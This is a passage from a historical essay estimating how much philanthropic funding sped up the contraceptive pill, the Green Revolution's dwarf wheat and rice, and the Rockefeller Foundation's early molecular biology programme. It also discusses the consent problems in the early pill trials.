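The first large trial began in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in April 1956, using only Searle's compound. The official reason was that Syntex's compound had shown slight masculinising effects in animals, but Pincus's long connection with Searle probably also influenced the choice. The researchers discovered that some batches had been accidentally contaminated with a trace of estrogen. Women taking the pure version bled more between periods, so Searle put the estrogen back. Pincus and Rock carried on even though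 Edris Rice-Wray, who ran the trial, reported in December that the pill prevented pregnancy but had too many side effects for general use.

Searle first asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug, Enovid, for menstrual disorders and infertility, and the FDA did so on 10 June 1957. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) describes starting with these uses as normal practice for a new hormone, and McCormick welcomed it as a "stepping stone". American doctors could prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. By 1959 more than 500,000 women were taking Enovid, officially for menstrual complaints.

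Searle then applied to sell it as a contraceptive. The application, with twenty volumes of data, was the largest the FDA had received, and the agency assigned it to a young doctor still finishing his specialist training. The FDA also surveyed 75 obstetricians and gynaecologists. It gave final approval on 23 June 1960, with a two-year limit on prescriptions. Many accounts date the approval to May, when the FDA announced that the drug was approvable.

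### What the women knew

In 1954 Pincus also tested the hormones on sixteen women and sixteen men at Worcester State Hospital, a psychiatric institution. Higgins, in *Enovid*, reports that these patients didn't know they were in a study and that nobody asked for their consent, which the rules of the time did not require. McCormick offered the hospital's director money for renovations in exchange for access to the patients.

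Accounts differ on what volunteers in the Puerto Rico trial were told. American Heritage, which interviewed members of the trial staff, says the staff warned every volunteer about unpleasant side effects and a remote risk of death. Higgins says the women knew that the pill prevented pregnancy but knew little or nothing about its side effects or experimental status. The researchers told women in the control group that they were taking part in a survey of family size.

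Higgins's version is more believable because the staff were describing their own conduct, and in 1957 Pincus gave one group of women the drug without any warning, to find out whether warnings were causing the side effects. The staff also could not have explained the risks properly. One of them, Anne Merrill, recalled that they weren't sure whether women who came off the pill would have both boys and girls.

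Later critics have accused the researchers of using poor women as guinea pigs. Higgins cites the journalist Erin Blakemore, who objects to the lack of informed consent and to the failure to complete autopsies on two women who died during the trial. The writer Linda Grant called the trials the most cursory for any drug the FDA had licensed. Junod and Marks think this is unfair to the regulators, who were weighing the pill against the dangers of pregnancy and who had reports from independent doctors as well as Searle's data. They also point out that contraceptive researchers had been adding up "woman-years" of use since the 1930s.

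However, adding up the years made the evidence look stronger than it was. The FDA's commissioner cited 897 women and 801.6 woman-years, which is less than eleven months each on average. In 1966 Britain's Medical Research Council estimated that blood clots killed 1.3 in every 100,000 users a year among women in their twenties, and 3.4 among those aged 35 to 44. Even at the higher rate, only about 0.03 deaths would be expected in Searle's data, so the trials had almost no chance of revealing the pill's most serious danger.

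### How many years did she save?

Searle's change of mind is good evidence that the pill would have come without McCormick. The company had thought no healthy woman would take a daily drug, but then women across the country asked their doctors for one. By early 1960, sales of Enovid for menstrual disorders were bringing in $37 million a year, about eighteen times as much as McCormick gave in total, so Searle no longer needed a donor to persuade it.

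Searle would probably have sold the hormone anyway, because Colton had made it for that purpose. By 1958 Edward Tyler, a Los Angeles physician, had been prescribing Syntex's norethindrone for menstrual problems and infertility under Parke-Davis's brand name, Norlutin. With two such drugs on the market and doctors like Rock using them, somebody would surely have noticed that patients weren't getting pregnant.

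But the demand of 1957 to 1959 depended partly on McCormick. Newsweek and other magazines had been reporting since 1956 on the oral contraceptive research she was funding. In July 1957 Searle wrote to doctors that Enovid would stop ovulation. Without Pincus's trials, fewer women would have known what to ask for. Junod and Marks also warn that nobody knows how many of the half a million users wanted a contraceptive and how many had a menstrual disorder.

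Rival companies' quick progress is weaker evidence than it seems that the pill would have come without McCormick, because they acted after Pincus had announced that the idea worked. British researchers were testing compounds from Schering and British Drug Houses on animals by October 1958, and Syntex's pill won American approval as a contraceptive in 1962.

The British chemical company ICI is an example of a late start that went wrong. According to Quirke (2017), in *Tamoxifen from Failed Contraceptive Pill to Best-Selling Breast Cancer Medicine*, the biologist Arthur Walpole surveyed the possibilities for ICI in 1956, and the company then set up a contraceptive project that concentrated on a different family of chemicals. The compound it made in 1962 stimulated ovulation in women and became a cancer drug instead.

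Another donor might have stepped in. John D. Rockefeller III had helped convene a conference on population in June 1952, where many participants favoured research on new contraceptives. Lasker said in another part of her oral history (Columbia University Libraries, 2006) that she would have liked to have something to do with the pill. But neither paid for it, and a programme like the Conservation Foundation's might have divided its money among twenty-five leads. McCormick concentrated hers on one laboratory, which probably saved time.

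A rough reconstruction gives some idea of the delay:

| Step | What happened | Without McCormick, fast | Without McCormick, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone on sale for menstrual disorders | 1957 | 1957 | 1959 |
| Large contraceptive trials begin | 1956 | 1959 | 1961 |
| Application to the FDA | 1959 | 1962 | 1966 |
| Approval as a contraceptive | 1960 | 1963 | 1967 |

Both columns assume that a company needs about two years of sales to see the demand. The fast column then allows the three and a half years that the real trials took. The slow column adds time for the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. The disaster became widely known in late 1961 and led to stricter drug testing. Junod and Marks think Enovid got through in a narrow window before this happened.

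So McCormick's money seems to have brought the pill forward by three to seven years, and four or five is a reasonable guess. The gain would be smaller if another donor had funded Pincus in 1954 or 1955. It would be larger if fear of a boycott had kept every company out even after they saw the sales, but Searle decided to take that risk fairly quickly.

### Did she change what kind of contraceptive people got?

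If these estimates are right, McCormick made the pill arrive sooner. She may also have steered contraception, since there is some evidence that other funders would have chosen a different method. Sanger wanted something a woman could swallow every morning, with or without her partner's consent, and McCormick shared her belief in contraception that women controlled. The Conservation Foundation wanted a method suited to villages in poor countries, ideally one that needed no training and lasted for months or years after a single application. It was as interested in methods for men as in methods for women.

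Pincus's laboratory had a possible starting point for a long-lasting method. In 1951 Chang put pellets of progesterone under the skin of rabbits, and a single pellet prevented ovulation for months. If population donors had been in charge, the first hormonal contraceptive might have been an implant or an injection. The pill would still have followed soon, because the companies were going to sell their hormones as tablets for menstrual disorders whatever the donors preferred. At most, McCormick probably caused the pill to arrive before implants and injections.

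The project did steer the technology in one small way, by shaping how women take the pill. Pincus persuaded Rock to stop the hormone for part of each month so that patients would still bleed. According to PBS, they expected controversy and wanted the pill to seem like part of a natural process. Rock later told the press that the pill merely extended the "safe period" on which the Church-approved rhythm method relied. Three weeks of hormones followed by a week's break is still a standard pattern. However, a company running its own trials might have chosen the same pattern, since patients taking a drug for menstrual disorders would presumably have expected to menstruate.

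### What the earlier arrival was worth

Even a few years' head start was valuable. The number of American women on the pill rose from 1.2 million in 1962 to more than 5 million in 1965. If the pill had arrived three years later and spread at the same pace, and use had levelled off at 5 million, American women would have had about 15 million fewer years of use by 1968. McCormick's $2 million comes to about 13 cents per year of use. At the British death rates, those years would also have included roughly 200 to 500 deaths from clots, although American Heritage notes that clots caused by pregnancy were far deadlier, at 30 per 100,000 a year.

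The best-known study of the pill's effect on women's careers is *The Power of the Pill* (2002), by the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. The pill spread quickly among married women after 1960, but many young single women could not get it until the late 1960s or early 1970s, when states lowered the age of majority or gave minors more power to consent to treatment. Because states did this at different times, Goldin and Katz could compare women who gained access at different ages depending on where and when they were born. They found that women with earlier access tended to marry later. They argue that early access also made long professional training easier for women to take on, and so helped bring more of them into careers such as law and medicine.

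Legal abortion arrived in many states at about the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), the economist Caitlin Myers reanalysed the changes in state law and concluded that access to abortion, much more than access to the pill, allowed young women to delay marriage and motherhood.

Even if Goldin and Katz are right about the pill's effect on careers, McCormick may deserve little credit for it. If state laws kept the pill from most young single women until about 1970, a pill approved in 1964 or even 1967 would still have been on sale when those laws changed. The years she saved would have mattered mainly to married women in the early 1960s, unless the pill's popularity with them helped lead states to change their laws.

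## The Green Revolution: did the foundations steer it, or did governments?

The Green Revolution was the spread of new varieties of wheat, rice and maize through Latin America and Asia, mostly from the mid-1960s. With enough water and fertiliser, these varieties produced far more grain per hectare than older ones. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for most of the early breeding. Governments supplied land, irrigation, fertiliser and guaranteed prices, so the foundations' contribution is much harder to isolate than McCormick's contribution to the pill.

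### How the breeders did it

The Rockefeller Foundation started its Mexican Agricultural Program in 1943. Norman Borlaug, who bred its wheat, first worked on stem rust, a fungus that can ruin a whole field just as the grain ripens. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, foreign wheats resisted rust better than Mexican ones but ripened too late, and high-yielding wheats caught it more easily than low-yielding ones. Borlaug had to make many crosses to find plants that resisted rust, ripened early and yielded well.

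From 1945 he grew two generations of wheat a year. He raised one crop at Chapingo, near Mexico City, and took the seed to Sonora, in the north-west, where the growing season came later. This "shuttle breeding" halved the time it took to develop a variety. Only plants that did well in both places survived the selection, so the resulting wheats could grow in many climates. Farmers received the first rust-resistant variety in 1948.

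The next problem was that traditional wheat and rice grow tall when heavily fertilised and then fall over, which farmers call lodging. In the mid-1950s the programme began crossing its wheats with Norin, a Japanese dwarf line obtained from the United States. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, explain that a short plant puts more of its energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves. Its stiff stem can also hold up a heavy head, so a farmer can add fertiliser without losing the crop.

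Peter Jennings, a breeder at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, propped up tall rice plants with bamboo sticks to test how much of the problem was lodging (falling over). According to Chandler's *An Adventure in Applied Science* (1992), the propped plants yielded about as much as lodging-resistant ones, and nitrogen fertiliser increased their yield but reduced that of tall plants without sticks.

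Robert Chandler, the institute's first director, describes in his book how its breeders produced IR8, which newspapers called "miracle rice". In late 1962 they made 38 crosses. The eighth was between Peta, a tall and vigorous Indonesian rice, and Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan. All the first-generation plants were tall, because the Taiwanese rice's shortness came from a single recessive gene. About a quarter of the 10,000 plants in the next generation inherited two copies of it and were short. The breeders discarded the tall and late plants, exposed the offspring of the others to rice blast disease, and chose the 298 best survivors. They planted the seed of each in its own row, and the third plant in row 288 became IR8.

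In trials abroad in 1966, IR8 yielded between 6 and 10 tonnes per hectare. The average yield in six large Asian rice-growing countries had been about 1.4 tonnes in the 1930s and was no higher in the 1950s. Trial plots overstate what a new crop yields on farms, but farmers near the institute who used to harvest less than 3 tonnes were getting more than 5. However, IR8's chalky grains broke in the mill, its cooked rice hardened as it cooled, and the plant was susceptible to bacterial blight.

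The new wheat and rice came quickly because the foundations' breeders could build on earlier research. Gollin and colleagues point out that researchers in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the breeders could start with excellent parent plants. For sorghum, millet and cassava, they had no comparable research to build on, and high-yielding varieties did not appear until the 1980s.

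### What the foundations paid for

John Ferrell, of the Rockefeller Foundation's health division, lobbied without success for a farm programme in Mexico throughout the 1930s. Then the Second World War forced the foundation to abandon its projects in Europe and Asia, while the Roosevelt administration was looking for ways to win Mexico as an ally. Henry Wallace, a corn breeder about to become US vice-president, toured Mexican farms in 1940. He told the foundation's president that nothing would do more for Mexico than better yields of corn and beans.

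In July 1941 the foundation sent three professors on a 5,000-mile tour of Mexico by station wagon. It signed an agreement with the Mexican government in 1943. The government set up an office to coordinate the programme and gave it 150 acres at Chapingo.

The programme was small. *Peasant Friendly Plant Breeding and the Early Years of the Green Revolution* (Harwood, 2019) puts its scientific staff at about half a dozen in the 1940s. By the mid-1950s it had 18 foundation scientists and more than 100 Mexican scientists. A similar programme in Colombia cost the foundation $6.2 million between 1950 and 1966.

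George Harrar, who had run the Mexican programme, and Warren Weaver proposed a rice institute in 1954 after touring Asia. It was too expensive for one foundation. Every government they consulted liked the idea, but each would pay only if the institute was in its own country, so the trustees shelved it.

The plan was revived at a lunch in New York in August 1958, where Forrest Hill of the Ford Foundation told Harrar, "We have some money. You have experience." The Rockefeller Archive Center repeats a story that the two men worked out the plan on a commuter train, but Chandler was at the lunch.

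Hill wanted research because Ford had already tried to do without it. Since 1951 the foundation had paid for village development in India, assuming that better farming methods already existed and villagers only needed to learn them. But when villagers fertilised their wheat and rice, the plants fell over and the harvest was no bigger. Hill concluded that Ford should have started with research.

Between them, the two foundations paid for almost 90 percent of the institute's first twelve years:

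| Millions of dollars, 1960–71 | Buildings and equipment | Running costs and projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | 7.5 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | – | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | – | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Others | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The figures come from Chandler, and the Rockefeller total includes his rough estimate of $1.5 million for staff the foundation paid directly. The foundations' $25 million is about twelve times what McCormick gave for the pill.

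The US and Canadian governments both had the chance to fund rice research abroad and didn't take it. In 1964 Chandler spent a day going from office to office at USAID's headquarters asking for support, and everyone turned him down. The agency had a policy against funding rice research abroad while the United States had surplus rice to export. In 1968 Canada's prime minister approved a grant, but politicians from the wheat-growing provinces blocked it because they thought Asian customers with more rice would buy less Canadian wheat.

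This is unusually good evidence of neglect, since these governments knew about the institute, could easily afford it, and refused for reasons unrelated to its prospects. But the foundations may have caused some of the neglect themselves. Chandler says USAID also thought an institute with two rich backers did not need more help.

USAID agreed to give general support in January 1969, after IR8 had already spread. By then the foundations had helped set up three more centres, in Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia, and neither foundation wanted to give any centre more than $750,000 a year. They invited the heads of the main aid agencies to a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, that April. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, then proposed a permanent group of donors, and the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) first met in May 1971.

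If both foundations had paid their maximum, the four centres would have received $6 million a year. The CGIAR's network had $64 million in 1976 and about $145 million in 1981, and its budget has since approached $1 billion. Few donors have handed over a programme so successfully. The foundations paid when governments would not, and governments later took over most of the funding.

### What governments supplied

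In February 1966 the institute had only 88 kilograms of pure IR8 seed. Its farm superintendent turned this into 71 tonnes in one season by planting single seedlings far apart. The institute gave 2 kilograms to any Philippine farmer who came to collect it, and 2,359 did.

The Philippine government worked on a larger scale. President Marcos visited the plots that June, and within days the institute promised to reserve 50 tonnes of seed for the country. A government agency bought the seed and distributed it to 43 selected growers, who harvested about 2,600 tonnes of seed in one season. In Laguna, the institute's home province, the governor and USAID ran a campaign that put IR8 on 52 percent of the rice land in about 18 months. By 1968 the Philippines was growing all the rice it needed for the first time in decades. This lasted two years, until poor weather and crop disease forced the country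 to import rice again.

Mexico had already shown how much a government could do. The state built irrigation works, subsidised the price of wheat and gave large farms generous credit. These measures helped Mexico become self-sufficient in wheat, which the archive center says happened by 1956. The rust-resistant varieties must have helped too. The archive center also credits the dwarf wheats with a dramatic rise in production, but according to Gollin and colleagues the programme only began work on them in the mid-1950s, so they can have had little to do with Mexico's self-sufficiency by 1956.

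The Cold War gave Western governments and foundations a reason to help. In 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation's advisers wrote that communism was making attractive promises to hungry people and that democracy had to deliver more. Ford officials feared that hunger would push South and Southeast Asia into the communist camp. Gollin and colleagues think it was no coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was being drawn into a war in Indochina.

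### India from 1963 to 1967

India invited Borlaug to assess its wheat in 1963. He sent four main varieties and more than 600 small samples to New Delhi. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that they yielded over 55 bushels an acre in their first year, when Indian wheat had stayed at 11 or 12.

When Borlaug returned in 1965, he found thin plots. The scientists had planted the Mexican seed without the fertiliser and weed control it needed. Two researchers he had trained in Mexico had followed the full method, and their wheat was thriving. Borlaug wrote a critical report, and India adopted the full method.

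In 1966 the government passed a law on seed supply and ordered 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed, the largest seed purchase in the world up to that time. The order cost more than $2.5 million, almost twice what the two foundations gave the rice institute that year. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted nearly 10 million hectares with the new wheats.

Rice followed a different route. In 1964 a senior Indian agricultural official named Chalam visited the institute in the Philippines and asked which variety yielded most. The answer was Taichung Native 1, a dwarf rice that breeders in Taiwan had developed in the mid-1950s. Chalam took home 2 kilograms in his suitcase. A Rockefeller officer arranged for India to get another ton from the institute, and the Taiwanese government gave 60 tonnes. By 1967 Indian farmers had grown it on more than a million hectares. IR8,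 which resisted disease better, then replaced it.

The regions that gained most from the new wheat, Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh, already had canals, improved seed and many farmers who owned their land, as The Wire's book review *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened* points out. According to a commentary from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, prices, government purchasing, groundwater and farm chemicals mattered at least as much as the seeds. This is consistent with the seeds' poor results in 1965, when they were used without the rest of the package. But fertiliser without the seeds had also failed in Ford's villages in the 1950s.

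### Did the new crops produce more food?

Gollin and colleagues compare crops because high-yielding varieties of different crops arrived at different times. Wheat varieties came out in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, and cassava in 1984. Nine minor crops, such as quinoa and fonio, never got any. If the new varieties raised yields, each crop's yield should rise relative to other crops in the same country soon after its new varieties were released, and not before.

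They find this in 90 developing countries. Before new varieties of a crop were released, its yield followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after release, its yield was 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after forty years it was 75 percent higher. The gain built up slowly because farmers took time to switch and breeders kept improving the varieties.

They then work out how much each country stood to gain from what its farmers were already growing in the early 1960s:

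Predicted yield = Σ s_k × e^(α_k × t_k)

Here s_k is the share of crop k in the country's food production before the new varieties, α_k is the extra annual yield growth they brought to that crop, and t_k is the number of years since they came out. A result of 1.5 means the new varieties raised the country's yields by half.

Suppose one country in 2010 grew four-fifths rice and one-fifth crops that never got new varieties, while another grew one-fifth rice and four-fifths cassava. With the average effects that Gollin and colleagues find, 1.3 percent a year for cereals and 0.9 percent for roots, new varieties would have raised yields by 62 percent in the first country and 37 percent in the second. For the average country the figure is 44 percent, excluding any gain from moving land and workers between crops.

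Countries that farmed mostly wheat, rice and maize stood to gain more from the Green Revolution. Their economies had grown at about the same pace as those of other countries before 1965, and they began to pull ahead around 1975. Gollin and colleagues calculate that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent, or $1,273, lower in 2010.

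They also estimate that the delay would have added 223 million people to the world's population. This complicates the popular claim that Borlaug saved a billion lives. The new crops seem to have reduced deaths, especially among infants, but they reduced births by more.

Glenn Davis Stone's figures for India are very different. *Historians rethink the Green Revolution*, summarizing Stone (2019), reports that annual growth in total food grain production slowed from 2.8 percent to 1.9 percent during the Green Revolution. Over ten years, the earlier rate would increase production by 32 percent and the later rate by 21 percent. Annual growth in rice production slowed from 3.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In his later article in The India Forum, Stone says instead that total production returned to its earlier growth rate. The choice of years may explain the difference between the two accounts, since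 a severe drought in 1965–67 came just as the Green Revolution began.

The drought also distorts the favourable figures. The archive center says India's food supply was growing by 4 percent a year by 1967–68, much faster than its population, but growth measured from a drought year almost always looks rapid.

Stone's comparison shows that the usual story about India is too simple. If the seeds had rescued the country from stagnation, growth in total production should have sped up, and it didn't. But he compares India with its own past, which assumes the old growth rate could have continued. Chandler says Asian countries had fed their growing populations mainly by planting more land, and that by the 1950s little suitable land was left. If that was true of India, yields had to rise faster just to keep production growing at the old rate. This can't explain what happened to rice, though, because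 Stone finds that growth in rice yields also slowed.

Gollin and colleagues make a better comparison, but their method has a different weakness. It controls for anything that affects all of a country's crops in a given year, such as the weather, but not for a government policy that favours one crop. When India raised the price of wheat just as the new seed arrived, farmers had reason to give wheat their best land and most of their fertiliser. Wheat yields would have risen relative to those of other crops even with the old seed, and this method would count that rise as an effect of the new seed.

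This problem is probably too small to explain the whole result. For it to do so, dozens of governments would have had to favour each crop, even one as minor as cowpeas, just when its new varieties came out. The effect for cereals also hardly changes when Gollin and colleagues leave out the seven countries that hosted research centres, which include India, Mexico and the Philippines.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Gollin and colleagues measure yield per hectare across the developing world, while Stone measures total output in India. New varieties could have raised yields in most places even if India's price policy mainly moved effort from pulses and maize into wheat. The findings do conflict if Stone means that the new varieties added no food anywhere, and Gollin and colleagues have the stronger evidence on that point. Gollin was on a panel that assessed the CGIAR's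 impact while he wrote early drafts, but the method is open enough for others to check.

### Would somebody else have bred them?

Neither study shows that the foundations were necessary. Gollin and colleagues estimate the losses from a ten-year delay, but they assume the length of the delay. They think companies or national research institutes might eventually have bred similar crops. They consider a delay of at least a decade a reasonable assumption, but say that nobody can know.

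Taiwan's dwarf rice is a good reason to think that the crops would have been developed without the foundations. Taichung Native 1 had the same short parent as IR8, and Taiwanese breeders released it several years before the foundations' institute opened. India's first million hectares of dwarf rice therefore owed nothing to the foundations' breeding. The institute did help make the variety known, since it had existed for years before Chalam saw it growing there. Norin, the source of the short straw in Borlaug's wheat, also came from outside the programme.

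The foundations added scale and free exchange of seed. India's national rice programme made no more than a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute averaged over 2,500 in its early years. By the end of 1962 the institute had nearly 7,000 varieties from 73 countries, and it sent seed to anyone who asked. A national programme had little reason to breed for its neighbours. Weaver and Harrar had already found that no Asian government would pay for an institute in another country.

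Chandler thought other agencies would very likely have achieved the same thing eventually, though "much later". This is believable, because he had good reason to make the institute sound indispensable. The foundations probably sped up the arrival of dwarf wheat and rice, perhaps by ten years, though that figure is a guess. If Gollin and colleagues are even roughly right about what a delay would have cost, the time saved was worth far more than the foundations spent.

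### Seeds for which farmers?

A stronger argument that the foundations steered the technology would be that they changed what kind of farming the new crops suited. Critics have long said that these crops suited rich farmers, who had irrigation and could afford fertiliser. Defenders usually reply that nobody knew how to help small farms at the time. Harwood rejects this because plant-breeding stations in Germany had been developing crops for peasants since about 1900, with good results.

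He also shows that the Mexican programme began with peasants in mind. Its advisers chose maize as the first crop because most small farmers grew it and most Mexicans ate it. American hybrid maize was unsuitable because farmers have to buy new seed every year, and Mexican peasants had no cash for it. The breeders therefore concentrated on "synthetic" varieties, a rougher kind of hybrid whose seed farmers could save and replant. The first ones, in 1948, yielded about 30 percent more than the standard variety. In some regions the programme raised yields by 20 to 30 percent just by introducing a maize that farmers elsewhere in Mexico already grew.

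Carl Sauer, a geographer who knew Mexico well, warned the foundation in 1941 that aggressive American plant breeders could "ruin the native resources for good and all" by pushing their commercial varieties. He considered Iowa, where farmers grew only a few kinds of hybrid maize, the worst possible model.

By the 1950s the programme was mainly helping large farms. Harwood thinks one of the main reasons was the weakness of Mexico's extension service, the officials who teach farmers new methods. The officials had no transport, so they answered letters and handed out leaflets, although many people in the countryside could not read. The foundation's advisers had agreed by 1946 that improving the service was urgent, but half a dozen scientists could not visit millions of farmers, and the ministry had other priorities. In 1948 the foundation hired a specialist to help design a better service, but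 he resigned the next year because the ministry would not cooperate.

Mexico's governments after 1940 wanted surplus food for the cities and expected it to come from big commercial farms. Wheat suited this policy. For every 100 farmers who grew maize, only 2 or 3 grew wheat, but the wheat farmers had larger, better-irrigated farms, could read, and had money to invest. The programme's staff found that work on wheat got results, and between about 1950 and 1970 wheat received about as much research money as maize.

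The foundation made some of these choices itself. Harrar told his superiors in 1946 that hiring an agricultural economist would be "dangerous", and the programme did not get one until 1956. Staff also kept quiet about land reform because they feared the government would throw them out. By one estimate, more than 80 percent of Mexican farming families were still living at or below subsistence level in 1960. The archive center describes the same period as a triumph, with Mexico self-sufficient in corn by 1948. Both accounts can be true, because a country can grow enough food while many of its farmers remain poor.

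In Mexico, the government had more influence than the foundation over which farmers benefited. The foundation had bred maize that peasants could use, but it relied on the state to distribute the seed, and the state favored other farmers. A large adopter can spread a donor's invention much further than the donor could, but it will usually spread the parts that serve its own plans.

The rice institute had less excuse, because it chose its own breeding goals. In 1962 its scientists decided to breed short rice that responded to fertiliser. Richard Bradfield, one of the three professors in the station wagon, later worked there and repeatedly criticised its focus on high-yielding rice for irrigated land. He said this ignored the two-thirds of Asia's rice farmers who had no irrigation or whose land did not suit rice alone. Africa, which depended more on cassava, sorghum and millet, gained little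 until much later. Donors were still trying to change that in the 2000s with the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa.

It is hard to say what would have happened if the foundations had bred for dry land instead. Edwin Wellhausen, who ran the maize work in Mexico, thought this would be harder, and in the 1970s he noted that few people were trying. Fertiliser-intensive farming would probably have reached Asia without the foundations, since Taiwan's dwarf rice also needed fertiliser and Ford's village workers were already promoting it in the 1950s. There was no similar push for varieties suited to poor farmers on dry land, so the foundations had the most room to steer there, but they mostly left that work alone.

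The direction that won had drawbacks. Stone reports that Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser for each ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980. India had plenty of manure but made almost no chemical fertiliser, so it replaced nearly free American wheat with fertiliser it had to buy abroad. Production of pulses and maize grew more slowly as farmers planted wheat, and by the mid-1970s India was importing food again. Only about 17 percent of the fertiliser farmers apply worldwide ends up in food. Much of the rest washes into rivers and lakes, and in Punjab heavy use of fertiliser and pesticides has contaminated the soil, water and food.

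India has not changed course despite these costs. Farmers can save and share the seed, but they must buy fertiliser every season, and the government has subsidised it since the new wheat arrived. In 2022, half a century after the foundations handed their centres over to the CGIAR, India spent $17.3 billion on imported fertiliser.

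## Molecular biology: does early money create a field or follow one?

Warren Weaver spent two decades bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology before he helped propose the rice institute in 1954. He ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, and in 1938 he began calling this work molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as proteins and DNA. Unlike Pincus and Borlaug, who each had a product to deliver, Weaver wanted scientists to ask different questions. His record is therefore a good place to look for evidence on whether a donor's money draws people into a field or follows them there.

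### How the foundation arrived at biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly paid for university buildings and endowments. One board gave the natural sciences $16 million between 1923 and 1929, and 98 percent of what it spent in the United States went to two institutions. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, argues that this giving helped American universities outgrow the foundation. By the middle of the decade the foundation's endowment was too small to influence all of academic science, so it had to fund a narrower range of work.

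The foundation could easily have chosen another field, and Kohler calls its choice "a matter of historical contingency". In September 1930 Max Mason, the foundation's president, hired the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr to run the division. Spoehr wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, focusing on energy and photosynthesis. He resigned after eleven months, and Mason turned to Weaver, a mathematician who had been his colleague at the University of Wisconsin. According to Mina Rees's *Warren Weaver* (1987), Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, but that he was the wrong man to lead the programme because he had no training in the subject.

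Chance played a much smaller part in the idea than in the funding. Kohler finds "nothing novel" in the idea. The geneticist T. H. Morgan and his school were already saying that the next big advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene, and several physicists, including Niels Bohr, were predicting a quantum revolution in biology. They lacked a patron. The science was becoming ready and the field was fairly neglected, so other funders might well have supported it later.

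Gilliam says on FreakTakes that about 80 percent of the division's budget went into molecular biology for about two decades, and he attributes this to Weaver's courage. Kohler's account gives more of the credit to the Depression. Weaver ended up with a concentrated programme partly because there wasn't enough money for the broad one he had asked for. His first plan, in the autumn of 1932, also covered the earth and atmosphere, the structure of matter, quantitative psychology and the theory of probability. Mason cut most of this, and the trustees removed earth science in 1934. The yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and the foundation still had to pay for promises made in the 1920s.

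He did need protection to keep it going. In 1934, while banks and businesses were failing, a committee of trustees reviewed the foundation's work. One trustee wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime, because he doubted that civilisation would last long enough to benefit from research. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, thought the grants would tempt scientists away from work they found interesting. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, expected important results only after a few decades.

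Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who wrote the review, kept the programme but told Weaver to choose his projects more carefully. Fosdick became the foundation's president two years later. The episode supports Gilliam's point about trust, since a less sympathetic reviewer could have ended the programme twenty years before its best-known results.

### Small grants for new instruments

Weaver usually gave a scientist or a small group about $6,700 a year for three years to work on a specific project. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, six in genetics, and seven in hormones and nutrition. At an average of $6,700 each, they would have cost about $260,000 a year, out of the division's annual budget of roughly $2 million.

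Many of the grants paid for applying a new instrument or technique to living things. Kohler gives these as typical examples:

- The Svedberg, in Uppsala, developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins separate by weight.
- In Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes, which behave chemically like ordinary atoms but can be followed through the body.
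- Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University studied the biological effects of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

At first Weaver relied on National Research Council committees to find researchers. As he learned more biology, he began looking for them himself, using contacts that the earlier Rockefeller boards had made in America and Europe. The Rockefeller Archive Center says he and his staff identified researchers who worked across disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems.

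Fellowships helped spread the new methods. Rheinberger explains that only a few places had each instrument, and that often only one team knew how to run it. Until the late 1950s, a scientist who wanted to use one generally had to go and work with the people who had built it. A donor could therefore move a technique from one country to another, or from physics into biology, by paying for a year abroad.

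Weaver was more cautious about young fields than Gilliam's advice to copy him suggests. In 1938 he called biophysics "an orphan subject" and noted that able young physicists avoided it because they had little chance of a permanent job. Building it up would have meant paying for professorships, laboratories and training, which the foundation was unwilling to do. He also kept most of his money out of nutrition, which already had support from government agencies and drug companies. He favoured biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, which had good laboratories, clear problems and a supply of recruits. He was putting new methods into established disciplines, which cost much less than starting a new one.

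There was still some risk. According to Gilliam, many key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years, and in 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to enter.

One of Weaver's most useful grants was outside the programme. In the spring of 1941, when Weaver was in London on war work, the Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to see him about penicillin. Florey could make only tiny amounts, and British factories were too busy with the war to help. Weaver arranged to pay for a trip to the United States, where Florey hoped to persuade companies with large fermentation plants to grow the mold. The trip was an inexpensive but decisive step, although a drug that mattered so much to the war would probably have reached American companies soon by another route.

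The Rockefeller Foundation dates its programme in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951. By the end, government and industry were starting to pay for the research on a larger scale, and the foundation says Weaver himself argued for winding down its support. He moved the division's attention to agriculture. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, two years after the programme ended.

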